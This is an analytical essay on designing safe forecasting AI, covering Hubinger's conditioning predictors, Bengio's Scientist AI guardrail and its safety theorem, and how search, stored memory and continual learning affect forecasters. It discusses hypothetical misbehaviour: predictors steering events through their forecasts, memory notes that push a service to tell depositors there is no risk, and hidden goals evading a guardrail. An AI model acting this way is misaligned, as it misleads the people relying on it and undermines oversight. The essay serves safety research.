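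The method also limits how advanced the requested work can be. If the evidence describes an achievement beyond any human team, the most likely explanation may be that an AI produced it. The model would then predict the output of an AI, possibly a hostile one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want to ask only for work that some group of people could have done.

Even a model with this training history might exploit its own influence after release, as Hudson also warned. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training on old text never rewarded the model for using its effects, but also didn't teach it to ignore them. For example, a model that forecasts share prices for traders could predict a fall that comes true because the prediction causes a sell-off. Their argument is about how training might generalise, and they do not claim to have seen a model do this.

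One remedy they consider is to implement the counterfactual oracle through a prompt, by asking the model about a world in which a random device has hidden its answer. They are pessimistic about it. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange had happened. Other AI systems might also still anticipate its answer and act on it. They conclude that the model probably has to predict worlds with no powerful AI. That could work for some research questions, but it would be a poor way to forecast a bank run among depositors who use AI themselves.

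Hubinger and colleagues also explain how a model could acquire goals without any feedback from outcomes. To predict people who plan years ahead, a model has to be able to represent that kind of planning, and further training could turn this ability into planning of its own. They think this is less likely for a predictor than for other AI systems, because prediction is a simple goal to learn and pretraining rewards only predicting the next piece of text. They are much less sure about reinforcement learning, after which the model might still be a predictor or might have become an agent. This uncertainty applies to most current products, since developers usually use reinforcement learning before release.

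Conditioning doesn't depend on fixed weights either. Hubinger and colleagues regard further training on ordinary text as basically fine because it continues what pretraining did, so the dataset can grow. They worry about new data that depend on the model, such as its own outputs. They also see a risk in feeding a model's answers back to it one after another, since it might choose early answers that make later ones easier to predict. The proposal therefore requires keeping the model's effects out of training and taking some care with memory, but these precautions do not determine how the model will treat its influence.

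### Scientist AI learns from records of who said what

With their Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues want training to give a definite answer where Hubinger and colleagues have to hope the model generalises well. Scientist AI does not start from a pretrained language model, and so far it consists of requirements and proofs, without a finished method for preparing the data.

The predictor, *Q*, estimates the probability Q(y | x) that a statement *y* is true, given a statement *x*. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from starting with a prior, P₀, and updating it on a dataset, Dₙ, of *n* records:

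Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The prior covers possible causal explanations of the world and favours short ones. Training minimises an error measure, *J*, which is zero only if *Q* agrees with the posterior, Pₙ, on every question. Nobody could compute Pₙ exactly, but depositors' reactions to a published forecast cannot change Pₙ.

The dataset states something as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. It records nearly everything else as a claim someone made, with the source and date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society web page that claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The dataset would record that the page made this claim, and the predictor would separately estimate whether the claim is true.

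A language model trained on many chairmen's statements can predict that the chairman of a troubled bank will say its deposits are safe. The Scientist AI predictor should be able to predict this too, but still give a low probability if asked whether the deposits are safe. In training, a component called the Explainer generates unobserved statements that might account for a record. If the record contains a claim, these must include the statement that the claim is true. The predictor then assigns probabilities to the statements and learns from how well they explain the data.

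Marking claims this way is meant to stop the predictor from adopting the goals of the people it reads about. It works only if the predictor still understands questions about what is true in areas such as politics or business, where almost all the records are claims. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test. They argue that a single fact, such as a bank's losses, is a simpler explanation of many people's statements than a separate reason for each. That seems plausible for facts with many independent witnesses, but less so for a secret that everyone involved has the same reason to deny.

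### What consequence-invariance requires

Two requirements keep the predictor's effects out of its training. Under Requirement 3.36, the training code must not favour or penalise a predictor because of the "realized, predicted, or desired" consequences of publishing its answers. This applies to the error measure, the rule for updating weights and the rule for choosing checkpoints.

Training may still teach the predictor to forecast the consequences of its own forecasts. If it estimates a 30 per cent chance of a bank run after a forecast of 0.8, but the dataset and prior support 68 per cent, training should correct the estimate. Training must not select a predictor because its forecasts would keep depositors calm, even if everyone wants them calm. The operator may compare checkpoints only by measures computed from the fixed dataset, not by their errors in live use.

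Requirement 5.4 expresses the same idea as a symmetry. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the predictor after the same rearrangement. If ν is the random process that turns one version of the predictor into the next, the requirement is

J(σQ) = J(Q) and ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁).

Suppose two banks are so alike that the prior and the records give no reason to expect one to fail before the other. Swapping their futures is then a permitted rearrangement. A training process that favoured predictors whose forecasts ruined the first bank would behave differently after the swap, so it would break the rule.

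The symmetry has limits, which Bengio and colleagues illustrate with a number that moves up or down one step at a time, partly in response to published forecasts. Exchanging up and down is a permitted rearrangement, so a predictor that respects the symmetry and pushes the number towards +5 must push equally hard towards −5. It therefore cannot push the number towards +5 from every starting point. It could still push the number towards 0, because the exchange leaves 0 unchanged. They also acknowledge that the requirement would be hard to check by watching a system's behaviour, and that they have not fully worked out how the two requirements relate.

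The training has to satisfy the symmetry, but a partly trained predictor may still violate it if its errors happen to favour one future over another. The design therefore needs further protection after training.

### The guardrail and the forecast nobody gets to see

Since the predictor can estimate the effects of its own answers, Scientist AI avoids the counterfactual oracle's systematic error. Ordinary code around the predictor looks for a forecast *q* that will still be right after publication:

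q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

The "do" means that the predictor treats publication as an outside intervention and works out what would follow. Bengio and colleagues use this to address the worry about performative prediction. The posterior has one value for each question, and self-fulfilling forecasts become a problem only when the code selects what to publish. If several forecasts satisfy the equation, the code might select the one with the lowest risk of harm. If none does, it can select the one that comes closest.

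This is a good answer as far as training is concerned. The published forecast still influences events, and the code may select it partly for that influence, but people can read the reason.

The guardrail then withholds the forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a harmful event, *H*, by at least a threshold α. The designers specify *H*, and its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. The next table applies the rule to the bank, with a run as the harmful event and an invented threshold of 0.5.

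| Added chance of a run if the forecast is 1 | Self-consistent forecast | Rise in log-odds compared with silence | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.211 | 0.06 | Release |
| 0.3 | 0.286 | 0.47 | Release |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.39 | Withhold |

In the last case, the bank's chance of a run stays at 20 per cent, whereas repeated refitting would have raised it to 50 per cent. The guardrail therefore protects the bank from the effects of an honest forecast, which the corrected scoring rules could not do. But it also means that the service gives no forecast when depositors are most nervous.

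Withholding an answer may also cause harm. If the service normally covers every bank and suddenly omits one, depositors could infer that the bank is in trouble. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where it is risky need separate analysis. They also recognise that many releases could each stay below α and together cause serious harm, so the designers have to limit the total as well.

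### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so it could let dangerous answers through if the predictor underestimated the harm of those answers. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor.

The theorem calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H*, compared with never answering, by more than a limit A_safe:

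logit Pₙ(H | do(use guarded Q)) − logit Pₙ(H | do(never answer)) > A_safe.

Here logit means log-odds. The theorem then groups predictors into bands with roughly the same training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band. At every training step *t*,

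Pr(Qₜ is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The theorem holds because the dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands cannot be higher. If R_shell were one in a billion, the probability would be at most one in a million with a C_bad of 1,000, but with a C_bad of a billion the bound would be 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

The safety argument therefore depends on both numbers being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove. They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They expect C_bad to be small because of consequence-invariance, which leaves training with no signal that points towards the dangerous predictors. Training could still favour these predictors by accident, through some property they share with accurate ones.

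As an illustration, they imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a one in a hundred chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Their theorem does not assume independence, but the illustration is still misleading because a neural network uses the same weights for every question. One learned mistake about how people become isolated could produce thousands of similar errors. In their appendix, they acknowledge the general problem that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors barely affect the training error.

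Bengio and colleagues use the same argument to answer the objection that goals may emerge without outcome feedback. A predictor might develop an internal process that pursues a goal, as Hubinger and colleagues fear for pretrained models. Such a process, they answer, would still need a rare pattern of errors to get past the guardrail, whatever the source of those errors. They hope that some hidden aims would also show up in the Explainer's written reasons, but concede that a network may have beliefs that never appear there. Consequence-invariance removes one cause of such goals, and the rest of the argument relies on their being rare.

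The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, Pₙ, rather than by real-world outcomes. If the dataset contains no sign of a hazard, an honest predictor could miss it and still count as safe. The designers have to assume that the posterior, used with the guardrail, would stay within A_safe. Given that assumption, a simpler result also shows that, with enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as it is. That result doesn't need C_bad or R_shell to be small, but it applies only in the limit.

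Nobody can compute C_bad or R_shell directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar training errors. This search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. For now, the theorem identifies what someone would have to show before calling a particular predictor safe.

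### May the next predictor learn from the last one's effects?

Scientist AI would go out of date like any other predictor, and new data for training its replacement would record some of its effects.

Bengio and colleagues allow such records into a later training run, but they also rule out any loop in which "deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors". The two rules seem to conflict. If records of last spring's bank runs enter the dataset, they change the posterior and so help determine which predictor the next training run produces.

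The rules are compatible only if "selection" has the narrow meaning of requirement 3.36. Last spring's runs may then change what the next predictor believes about banks, but they may not be used to credit any candidate for its influence. This is probably what they intend, because whenever they explain the ban in detail, they apply it to feedback into the "current training run" and repeat the permission for later runs.

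Their formal definitions also fit this reading, but they don't cover effects that carry over from one run to the next. The rearrangements in requirement 5.4 never alter the past. By the time the second run begins, the first predictor's forecasts and their effects are in the past, so the requirement doesn't test for them. Ten successive runs could each satisfy it without anyone examining their combined effect. The safety theorem likewise covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave interactions among several to future work.

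How much harm the gap allows depends on how the operator records old forecasts. In the refitting example, the operator tracked only how often runs occurred, so the forecasts kept rising. A Scientist AI dataset would record each forecast next to its outcome. If the forecasts had varied enough, the next predictor could learn that the chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.6*p*, and that publishing no forecast would return it to 0.2. That history would then make the service safer. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and including the results in the dataset. They want the predictor to learn about effects like its own, provided that training never rewards it for producing them.

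Even perfect records would leave two problems. The guardrail withholds the most alarming forecasts, so the next dataset will contain little about how depositors respond to them. The argument also assumes that nobody has skewed the dataset to bring about some effect, but an earlier predictor has influenced the events it records. The distortion may be minor if that predictor was safe, but if it was dangerous, its successor is trained on a history that a dangerous predictor helped to make. Training would not have rewarded the earlier predictor for skewing the data, but it could have done so anyway if it had acquired goals by accident.

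### Agents built around a predictor

Anyone with access to a good predictor can use it to build an agent. A short program could list possible actions, get the predictor's estimate of the probability that each would achieve a goal, carry out the most promising one, and repeat. The system as a whole would pursue whatever goal its user gave it, even though the predictor remained disinterested.

Bengio and colleagues accept this and exclude deliberate misuse from their guarantee. They also use the same arrangement to answer critics who say that useful AI has to act, and that a competitive system must run experiments, search for information and adapt as it goes. They reply that surrounding code can do these things openly while the predictor checks for harm. The code may call tools to improve an answer to the current question, but it must not train the predictor to steer the world through those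 calls. Training the predictor on such interactions and their results would "reintroduce" the pressure that the design is meant to exclude.

A goal written in readable code is easier to inspect, but not necessarily safe to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues describe a program that always takes the action after which, according to a predictor, cameras will show the most happy people. It could easily choose an action that makes people look happy on camera when they aren't. A predictor that answers questions about facts as well as appearances would help, if its understanding of those questions remained correct under a determined search for exceptions.

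A system can also learn from outcomes through the code around the predictor. A company could freeze the predictor's weights but train the component that proposes actions on how well those actions turned out. The combined system would then learn from its effects, even though the predictor stayed frozen. How well a fixed guardrail would hold up against such an agent is a separate question. If the company then adjusted the guardrail because it blocked too many profitable actions, the guardrail's training would no longer be consequence-invariant.

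### Why fixed weights do not settle the matter

None of these designs needs the weights to stay fixed after release. The theorem for Scientist AI holds at every training step, so the bound would apply to each version an operator released while training continued on the same dataset.

Frequent updates reduce the safety margin. If each version has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of 1,000 published versions is dangerous could be as high as one in a thousand. Releasing fewer versions reduces this risk and gives testers more time with each, but the theorem does not require fewer releases.

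Scientist AI needs the dataset to stay fixed during each run, because a changing dataset would change the target and might let the current predictor's effects into it. The ban on memory between questions is an additional safeguard, but the central requirement is consequence-invariance, both in training and in choosing between versions.

Fixed weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for the safety argument. Suppose a company trained a forecaster for a year with a reward for keeping depositors calm, then stopped all training and released it. Its fixed weights would still contain whatever it had learned from the reward about calming people with false figures. An inspector would need to know how the company had trained and selected this forecaster to tell it from an honest one whose weights were also fixed.

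## What frozen weights cost a predictor, and what retrieval and memory restore

Most predictors in use have fixed weights, which make them less accurate over time and do not make them safe. A frozen predictor lacks facts about events after its training. Some of the relations it learned between facts may also no longer hold, and search helps less with outdated relations than with missing facts.

If the bank-run forecaster finished training in January and the bank's chief executive resigned in March, one news article can supply the missing fact. Now suppose that during the years its training data cover, one in ten banks that lost 5 per cent of their deposits in a day went on to have a run. Then a new payment system lets depositors move their savings in seconds, and the figure rises to four in ten. Even when given the exact size of yesterday's loss, the forecaster may still output 10 per cent.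 This kind of change in the relation between evidence and outcome is called concept drift. The weights fix a function *f* that turns evidence *x* into a probability, while the true probability P(y | x) has moved from 0.1 to 0.4. Better evidence changes *x* but not *f*. Under squared error, the outdated relation adds (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.09 to the expected error of every such forecast.

A loan-scoring model that takes a fixed list of numbers can adjust to drift only through new training. A language model takes text as input, so it can also read about the drift. If someone writes an article explaining that runs have become four times as likely after a bad day, the model can find it through search, as it would any other missing fact. Search helps much less with drift that nobody has written about, because the model would have to work it out from individual cases.

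### Five years of daily questions

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured how language models' accuracy changes as questions move past the end of their training data. To build their benchmark, Daily Oracle, they took six news articles for each day from January 2020 to December 2024, from outlets such as CNN and NPR. They had a language model write true-or-false and multiple-choice questions that each article answered, then filtered the questions on seven criteria, including whether the answer was unknown before the article appeared. This left 31,510 questions, such as where the second known American case of bird flu in a human would be reported by March 2024.

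Eight models first answered without any help. Between the start and the end of the period, their average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7 to 50.7 per cent, about the same as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25 per cent, it fell from 58.3 to 51.7 per cent. Dai and colleagues report these as relative declines of 21.55 and 11.33 per cent.

The true-or-false figure overstates the loss of skill because two models, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, often refused to predict. Refusals counted as wrong answers, which took their accuracy well below 50 per cent. The other six models averaged 66.7 per cent in 2020 and 57.2 per cent in 2024.

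A more serious difficulty is that much of the period came before the models' training data ended, so a model could answer many of the early questions from memory. The decline therefore mixes lost recall with worse forecasting. GPT-3.5 is the best test of forecasting alone, because its data ended in September 2021. It got 59.4 per cent of true-or-false questions right in 2022, 57.1 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. It was a weak forecaster, but lost only about three points in two years. GPT-4's data ended in April 2023, and its multiple-choice accuracy fell by ten points that year and five the next. Its true-or-false accuracy fell by nine points between 2020 and 2022, held steady in 2023 and fell by almost four more points in 2024. On multiple-choice questions, several models lost accuracy fastest around the end of their training data, probably because the data no longer contained the answers.

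Dai and colleagues then added search. For each question, a simple search program supplied the five most relevant articles from a news archive, all published at least a day before the answer came out. In some runs the archive ended earlier. Mixtral did better with a more recent archive, and its accuracy dropped as soon as the questions passed the archive's last date. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with old articles than with none. With every archive, accuracy still declined over the years.

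Finally, Dai and colleagues gave the models the article each question came from, which turned forecasting into reading comprehension. Accuracy rose to around 90 per cent, but for most models it was still lower on later articles. They conclude that the models' internal representations had become outdated and that models need continued training. They may be right, but part of the decline could have a simpler cause, since a model might remember an event in 2020 from training but had only the article's text for an event in late 2024. The experiment doesn't separate this advantage from the effect of outdated representations.

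### How search feeds a forecast

Current forecasting systems search far more thoroughly than this. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting startup Mantic, describes a system in which research agents search for information relevant to a question. To predict whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, for example, they would look for a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by the president and news about Venezuela's economy. The system summarises what they find and puts it in the prompt of a second model, which describes several scenarios, gives each a weight, and estimates when the event would happen in each.

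For the bank, the model might give a weight of 0.3 to a scenario where bad results leak and the chance of a run by Friday is 50 per cent, and 0.7 to a quiet week where the chance is 4 per cent. The forecast would be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.04, or about 18 per cent. If the leak happened on Tuesday, Wednesday's search would find it, and the scenario weights would change while the neural network's weights stayed the same.

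*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a similar system that adds a supervisor to reconcile conflicting forecasts and a final statistical correction. Such systems can read sources that few human forecasters would bother with. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an agent made by the startup Preseen interpreted Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

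*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which brings together studies by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, reports that removing search from the AIA system multiplied its squared error by 3.6 in a live test. It also reports a squared error of 0.1002 for the full system on 64 live questions. If both figures come from the same test, the error without search was about 0.36. Always answering 50 per cent would have scored better, at 0.25, presumably because the model without search made confident forecasts from outdated information.

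Mantic's experiments also suggest that current information can matter more than extra training. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions that had already been settled. Without the research and special forecasting tools, the trained model never did as well as a copy that had them but lacked the extra training. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the research from that of the tools.

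### Bots against the best human forecasters

Tests on questions whose outcomes are already known can overstate a system's skill, because the model or its search tool may have seen the answer. Live tournaments avoid this problem. The one described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* ran from January to April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. A team of the best bots averaged 1.25 points per question below the professionals, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

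The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, used fixed weights and search. Its maker says it runs several news and web search services in parallel and passes the results to commercial language models, which it does not train.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the scores of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Cassi's system retrieves recent information and combines several models. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable every year.

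On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article says that bots of this kind use general language models and read the news, but it doesn't describe Liang's design. He cannot have trained a large model from scratch on that budget, so his bot most likely uses search and a model with fixed weights, although he could have afforded some fine-tuning.

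Mantic's result in the autumn 2025 Cup is a better-documented example. Its system beat most of the professionals and the combined forecast of the Metaculus community, using research and a model that Mantic had not fine-tuned. Both results come from competitions that lasted a few months, and Telling the Future compares such competitions to exhibition games rather than strict tests.

### What Anthropic's "dreaming" does

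Besides searching what other people have written, a system can use stored memory to keep what it has learned from its own work. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a feature called dreaming, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026). The feature is part of Claude Managed Agents, a service for building agents on Anthropic's models, and is separate from OpenAI's ChatGPT feature of the same name.

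Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a way to revise agents' memory without changing the model's weights. Each agent saves notes as it works. On a schedule, a separate process reads the agents' past sessions and notes and looks for patterns that one agent could not see alone, such as repeated mistakes, methods that several agents have settled on, and preferences shared across a team. It then reorganises the notes to keep the useful ones easy to find. The customer can let these changes take effect automatically or review them first. Agents use the revised notes in later sessions.

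Anthropic describes the result as "self-learning systems". Its most striking evidence comes from Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. In Harvey's own tests, its agents completed about six times as many tasks once they remembered things like workarounds for awkward file types. Completion rates cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the agents must have been failing at least about five in six tasks before the change. Memory may add much less for an agent that already does its job well.

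Such notes would help a forecaster remember that a regulator publishes deposit figures on Tuesdays, or that one of its tables is in thousands. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions a bot that lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake with units.

Notes could also record drift, such as bank runs now following a bad day four times in ten. But bank runs are rare, so it might take years to collect enough cases to be sure of the change. The model also has to interpret every note with its existing weights, a limit that Byrnes's linear algebra example illustrates.

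A predictor can't use search or memory to look up what would have happened under a different choice. News reports cover what happened after a forecast came out, but not what depositors would have done without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts its author spoke to expected AI systems to improve gradually at conditional questions, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters. This weakness is more serious for a guardrail than for a tournament bot, because a guardrail has to estimate what would follow if someone took an action or published an answer.

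### When a forecaster reads about its own forecasts

A predictor with search can easily come across its own forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes probabilities and reasoning from the startups Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch on an open web page. Some forecasts may also be starting to influence events. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasting was probably already having a small effect on financial markets, because customers use it when they trade.

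In the bank example, publishing a forecast *p* makes the chance of a run 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Suppose the service searches every quarter for the latest frequency of runs at similar banks and publishes it as its forecast. Its forecasts will climb from 0.2 towards 0.5, as they did under repeated refitting, even though the weights never change.

Search can therefore do as much harm as refitting. But it doesn't push the forecasts towards 0 or 1, because nothing selects forecasts by their scores, and the service's training is still consequence-invariant.

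The operator could make matters worse by blocking articles about the service's own forecasts. The banks' published accounts would still show the withdrawals but not their cause, so the forecaster could wrongly attribute the effect of its own forecasts to growing weakness in the banks. It would be better to give the forecaster the forecasts and outcomes together, and to have a guardrail check the effect of publishing the next forecast.

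### A memory that keeps score

Stored memory can bring back the incentive that search leaves out. Suppose that in one month the service publishes a forecast of 0.3 for 100 similar banks and 0.1 for another 100. If the results match the averages, its records will show this:

| Published forecast | Runs per 100 banks | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38 | 0.242 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 0.218 |

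A process that looks for repeated mistakes might save the note "Low forecasts have scored better for banks like these, so go lower." The next month the service publishes forecasts of 0.1 and 0, which get average errors of 0.218 and 0.200, and the process saves the same note again. The service ends up telling depositors that there is no risk when one bank in five will have a run. The weights have not changed since release, but the notes have had the effect of training on outcomes.

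The same records could support a factual note: "Runs occurred at 38 of every 100 banks after forecasts of 0.3, and at 26 of every 100 after forecasts of 0.1." The service can use this to estimate its own influence. Raising the forecast by 0.2 added 0.12 to the chance of a run, so each unit of forecast adds 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × 0.3 from 0.38 gives 0.2, the chance of a run with no forecast. By this estimate, the banks would be much safer if the service published no forecast. A model that already had a goal could misuse this knowledge, but the note does not favour forecasts for the effects they had.

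The safety argument therefore still holds with the factual note but fails with the note about scores. Bengio and colleagues' rule against rewarding consequences applies to training, so it does not cover a notes file, but their separate ban on memory between questions rules such a file out. An operator that lifted this ban to use something like dreaming would have to apply the rule to the notes as well.

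That would take care, because dreaming is partly meant to find repeated mistakes, and a missed forecast looks like a mistake. Anthropic lets customers review the changes, but a reviewer could easily take "go lower" for ordinary advice about overconfidence. One safer option is to keep scores only for forecasts that nobody saw, as the counterfactual oracle does.

Anthropic launched a feature called "outcomes" alongside dreaming. A separate grader compares an agent's work with the customer's written criteria, and the agent tries again if the work falls short. Despite its name, the feature is probably no riskier for a forecaster than dreaming, because the grading is based on the work itself and not on its later effects in the world.

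Outcomes already influence many forecasting bots without any change to the model's weights. One common method is Platt scaling, which adjusts a model's forecast *p* to

p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b),

where logit(*p*) is the log-odds of *p* and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The developer chooses the two numbers *a* and *b* to make past forecasts fit their outcomes. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, this lowered the squared error of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. If the bank service used it on its published forecasts, they would rise towards 0.5 as they did under refitting.

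People also change their bots' instructions in response to results. Two-thirds of the winners surveyed after the autumn 2025 tournament had reviewed their bots' output by hand, and the maker of the best open-source bot reviews its biggest misses every month. Others wipe a bot's memory and rerun it on old questions to see which instructions would have worked best, as Hindustan Times describes. A new forecast cannot change an event that is already over, so these reruns too are closer to refitting than to rewarding influence. Choosing between two versions by their live records is more dangerous, because each version's forecasts may have affected the events it was scored on.

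None of this matters much in a tournament, because a bot's forecast of how many cars Tesla will deliver has almost no effect on the deliveries. The same habits would be a real problem in a forecasting service that depositors or traders followed closely.

### How long fixed weights can last

The spring 2026 tournament included a test of how well an old model forecasts with current news. Metaculus entered 65 bots that used the same prompt with different models. Its bot based on OpenAI's o3, which had come second overall in the second quarter of 2025, came fourth among the 65, with an average score of 8.46. A bot using the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.62, and the best of the 65, which used GPT-5.1, scored 11.32, though the margins of error overlap. By then o3's weights were nearly a year older, but with current news it was still about as good as some of its successors.

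However, it did not make the top 20 among all the bots. Scores in these tournaments are relative, so it could have fallen behind without getting worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that new models improve by about 0.9 points a month, and that good search and other additions are worth 5 to 11 points, or about nine months of progress. A company that never replaced its model could lose that advantage within about a year, even if search kept all its facts up to date.

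The kind of memory that threatens the safety argument may not help a forecaster much. *What AI forecasting strategy works best?*, a Metaculus survey of people who entered bots in the spring, compared the bots' features with their scores. Letting a language model improve part of the system by testing it against a score correlated at only 0.04 with performance, and reviewing the output by hand had no correlation. Reading web pages in full correlated at 0.33, and checking similar questions or markets at 0.34. With about 40 bots and 33 features, none of these results was statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that gathering information helps more than studying past scores.

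Fixed weights and good search can probably meet nearly all of the demand for current forecasts about the next few months, as long as the questions depend mostly on published information and the weights are no more than about a year old. The evidence is much thinner for longer periods. The Cup covers only four months, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them properly on questions that take years to settle. Nobody has shown that search could keep a model competitive for five years, or make up for drift that no one has described.

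## Updating a predictor's weights after release

When the relations between facts change and nobody has written about it, search is little help, and the bank-run forecaster may repeat the same error until its operator updates its weights. Some update methods train the forecaster on a large record of events, in which the effects of its own published answers are only a small part, while others use those effects as the reward.

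### Retraining on newer text

The simplest way to update a forecaster's weights after release is to train it further on text that has appeared since its last training run. This can change every weight. The forecaster learns new facts, and can learn new relations between them if enough of the text reflects those relations. Some of the text will describe old forecasts and what depositors did next, but training on it doesn't reward forecasts for having come true.

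*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers usually can't keep training the same network as new text arrives, because the new data have too much effect or too little. When there was a lot of new data, developers most commonly discarded the network and trained another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that may cost millions of dollars each time.

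### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Training a network on new material can make it worse at things it could already do, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Each update reduces the error on the current example without taking into account the error on older ones. Because the same weights serve many purposes, a forecaster trained for a month only on banking news might get worse at interpreting election results. Mixing in old examples limits the damage, but the developer has to pay to train on them again.

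Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, demonstrated it with ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. They paired up its 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The network trained on one pair, was tested on new pictures from that pair, and then moved on to the next. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so falling scores meant that the network was learning less well. It got up to 88 per cent right on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a much simpler linear network, or worse.

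In a second experiment, a network learned 100 categories of pictures, five at a time. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, but after 40 categories it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Forgetting could not explain this, because the network kept practising the old categories. The decline was more severe in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-shaped robot got better at walking for about 3 million steps, then much worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every time, although nothing in its surroundings had changed.

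Many units in these networks had stopped responding to almost anything. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step. It eliminated the loss of learning ability in the experiment with 100 categories. A simple penalty on large weights also let the ImageNet network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks, so the problem looks solvable in small networks. A comparable study of large language models was not feasible in 2024 because it would have taken thousands of times as much computation as training one network.

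### Nested Learning, test-time training and self-distillation

Several newer methods are designed to let a language model keep learning without being retrained from scratch. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, treat a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. An ordinary language model has only the two extremes of speed. Its attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, responds to everything in the context window, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

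Behrouz and colleagues' Hope model adds blocks of weights that update at intermediate speeds. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they have learned, and the slow blocks keep it for longer. When one block loses something, the model can partly recover it from the others. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on learning a new language, adding new categories and answering questions about unfamiliar documents, but they present their models as proofs of concept.

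If the bank-run forecaster worked like Hope, it might read a report on Wednesday that Monday's forecast had alarmed depositors and store this in its weights without a separate training run. It would learn what the report said without being rewarded for the forecast, so this would be more like adding to a notes file than like reinforcement learning. However, an operator can find and delete "go lower" in a notes file, but would have much more trouble finding the same lesson in the weights.

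Test-time training changes the weights for one question at a time. Before answering, the system trains briefly on related material, and it usually restores the original weights afterwards. The bank-run forecaster might train on last month's withdrawals at similar banks, make its forecast and reset. The reset stops lessons from building up between questions, although the training material could still contain the effects of earlier forecasts. The drawback is that every question requires a small training run. Behrouz and colleagues say that recent attempts to get beyond fixed weights tend to require a lot of computation, need external components, generalise poorly or risk forgetting.

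*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as teacher and student. Only the teacher has a worked example in its context window. The student writes an answer, and training makes lasting changes to its weights so that it responds more like the teacher. The worked example might show how to read a regulator's new deposit tables. The model can already read the tables with the example in view, and after training it should be able to read them without the example.

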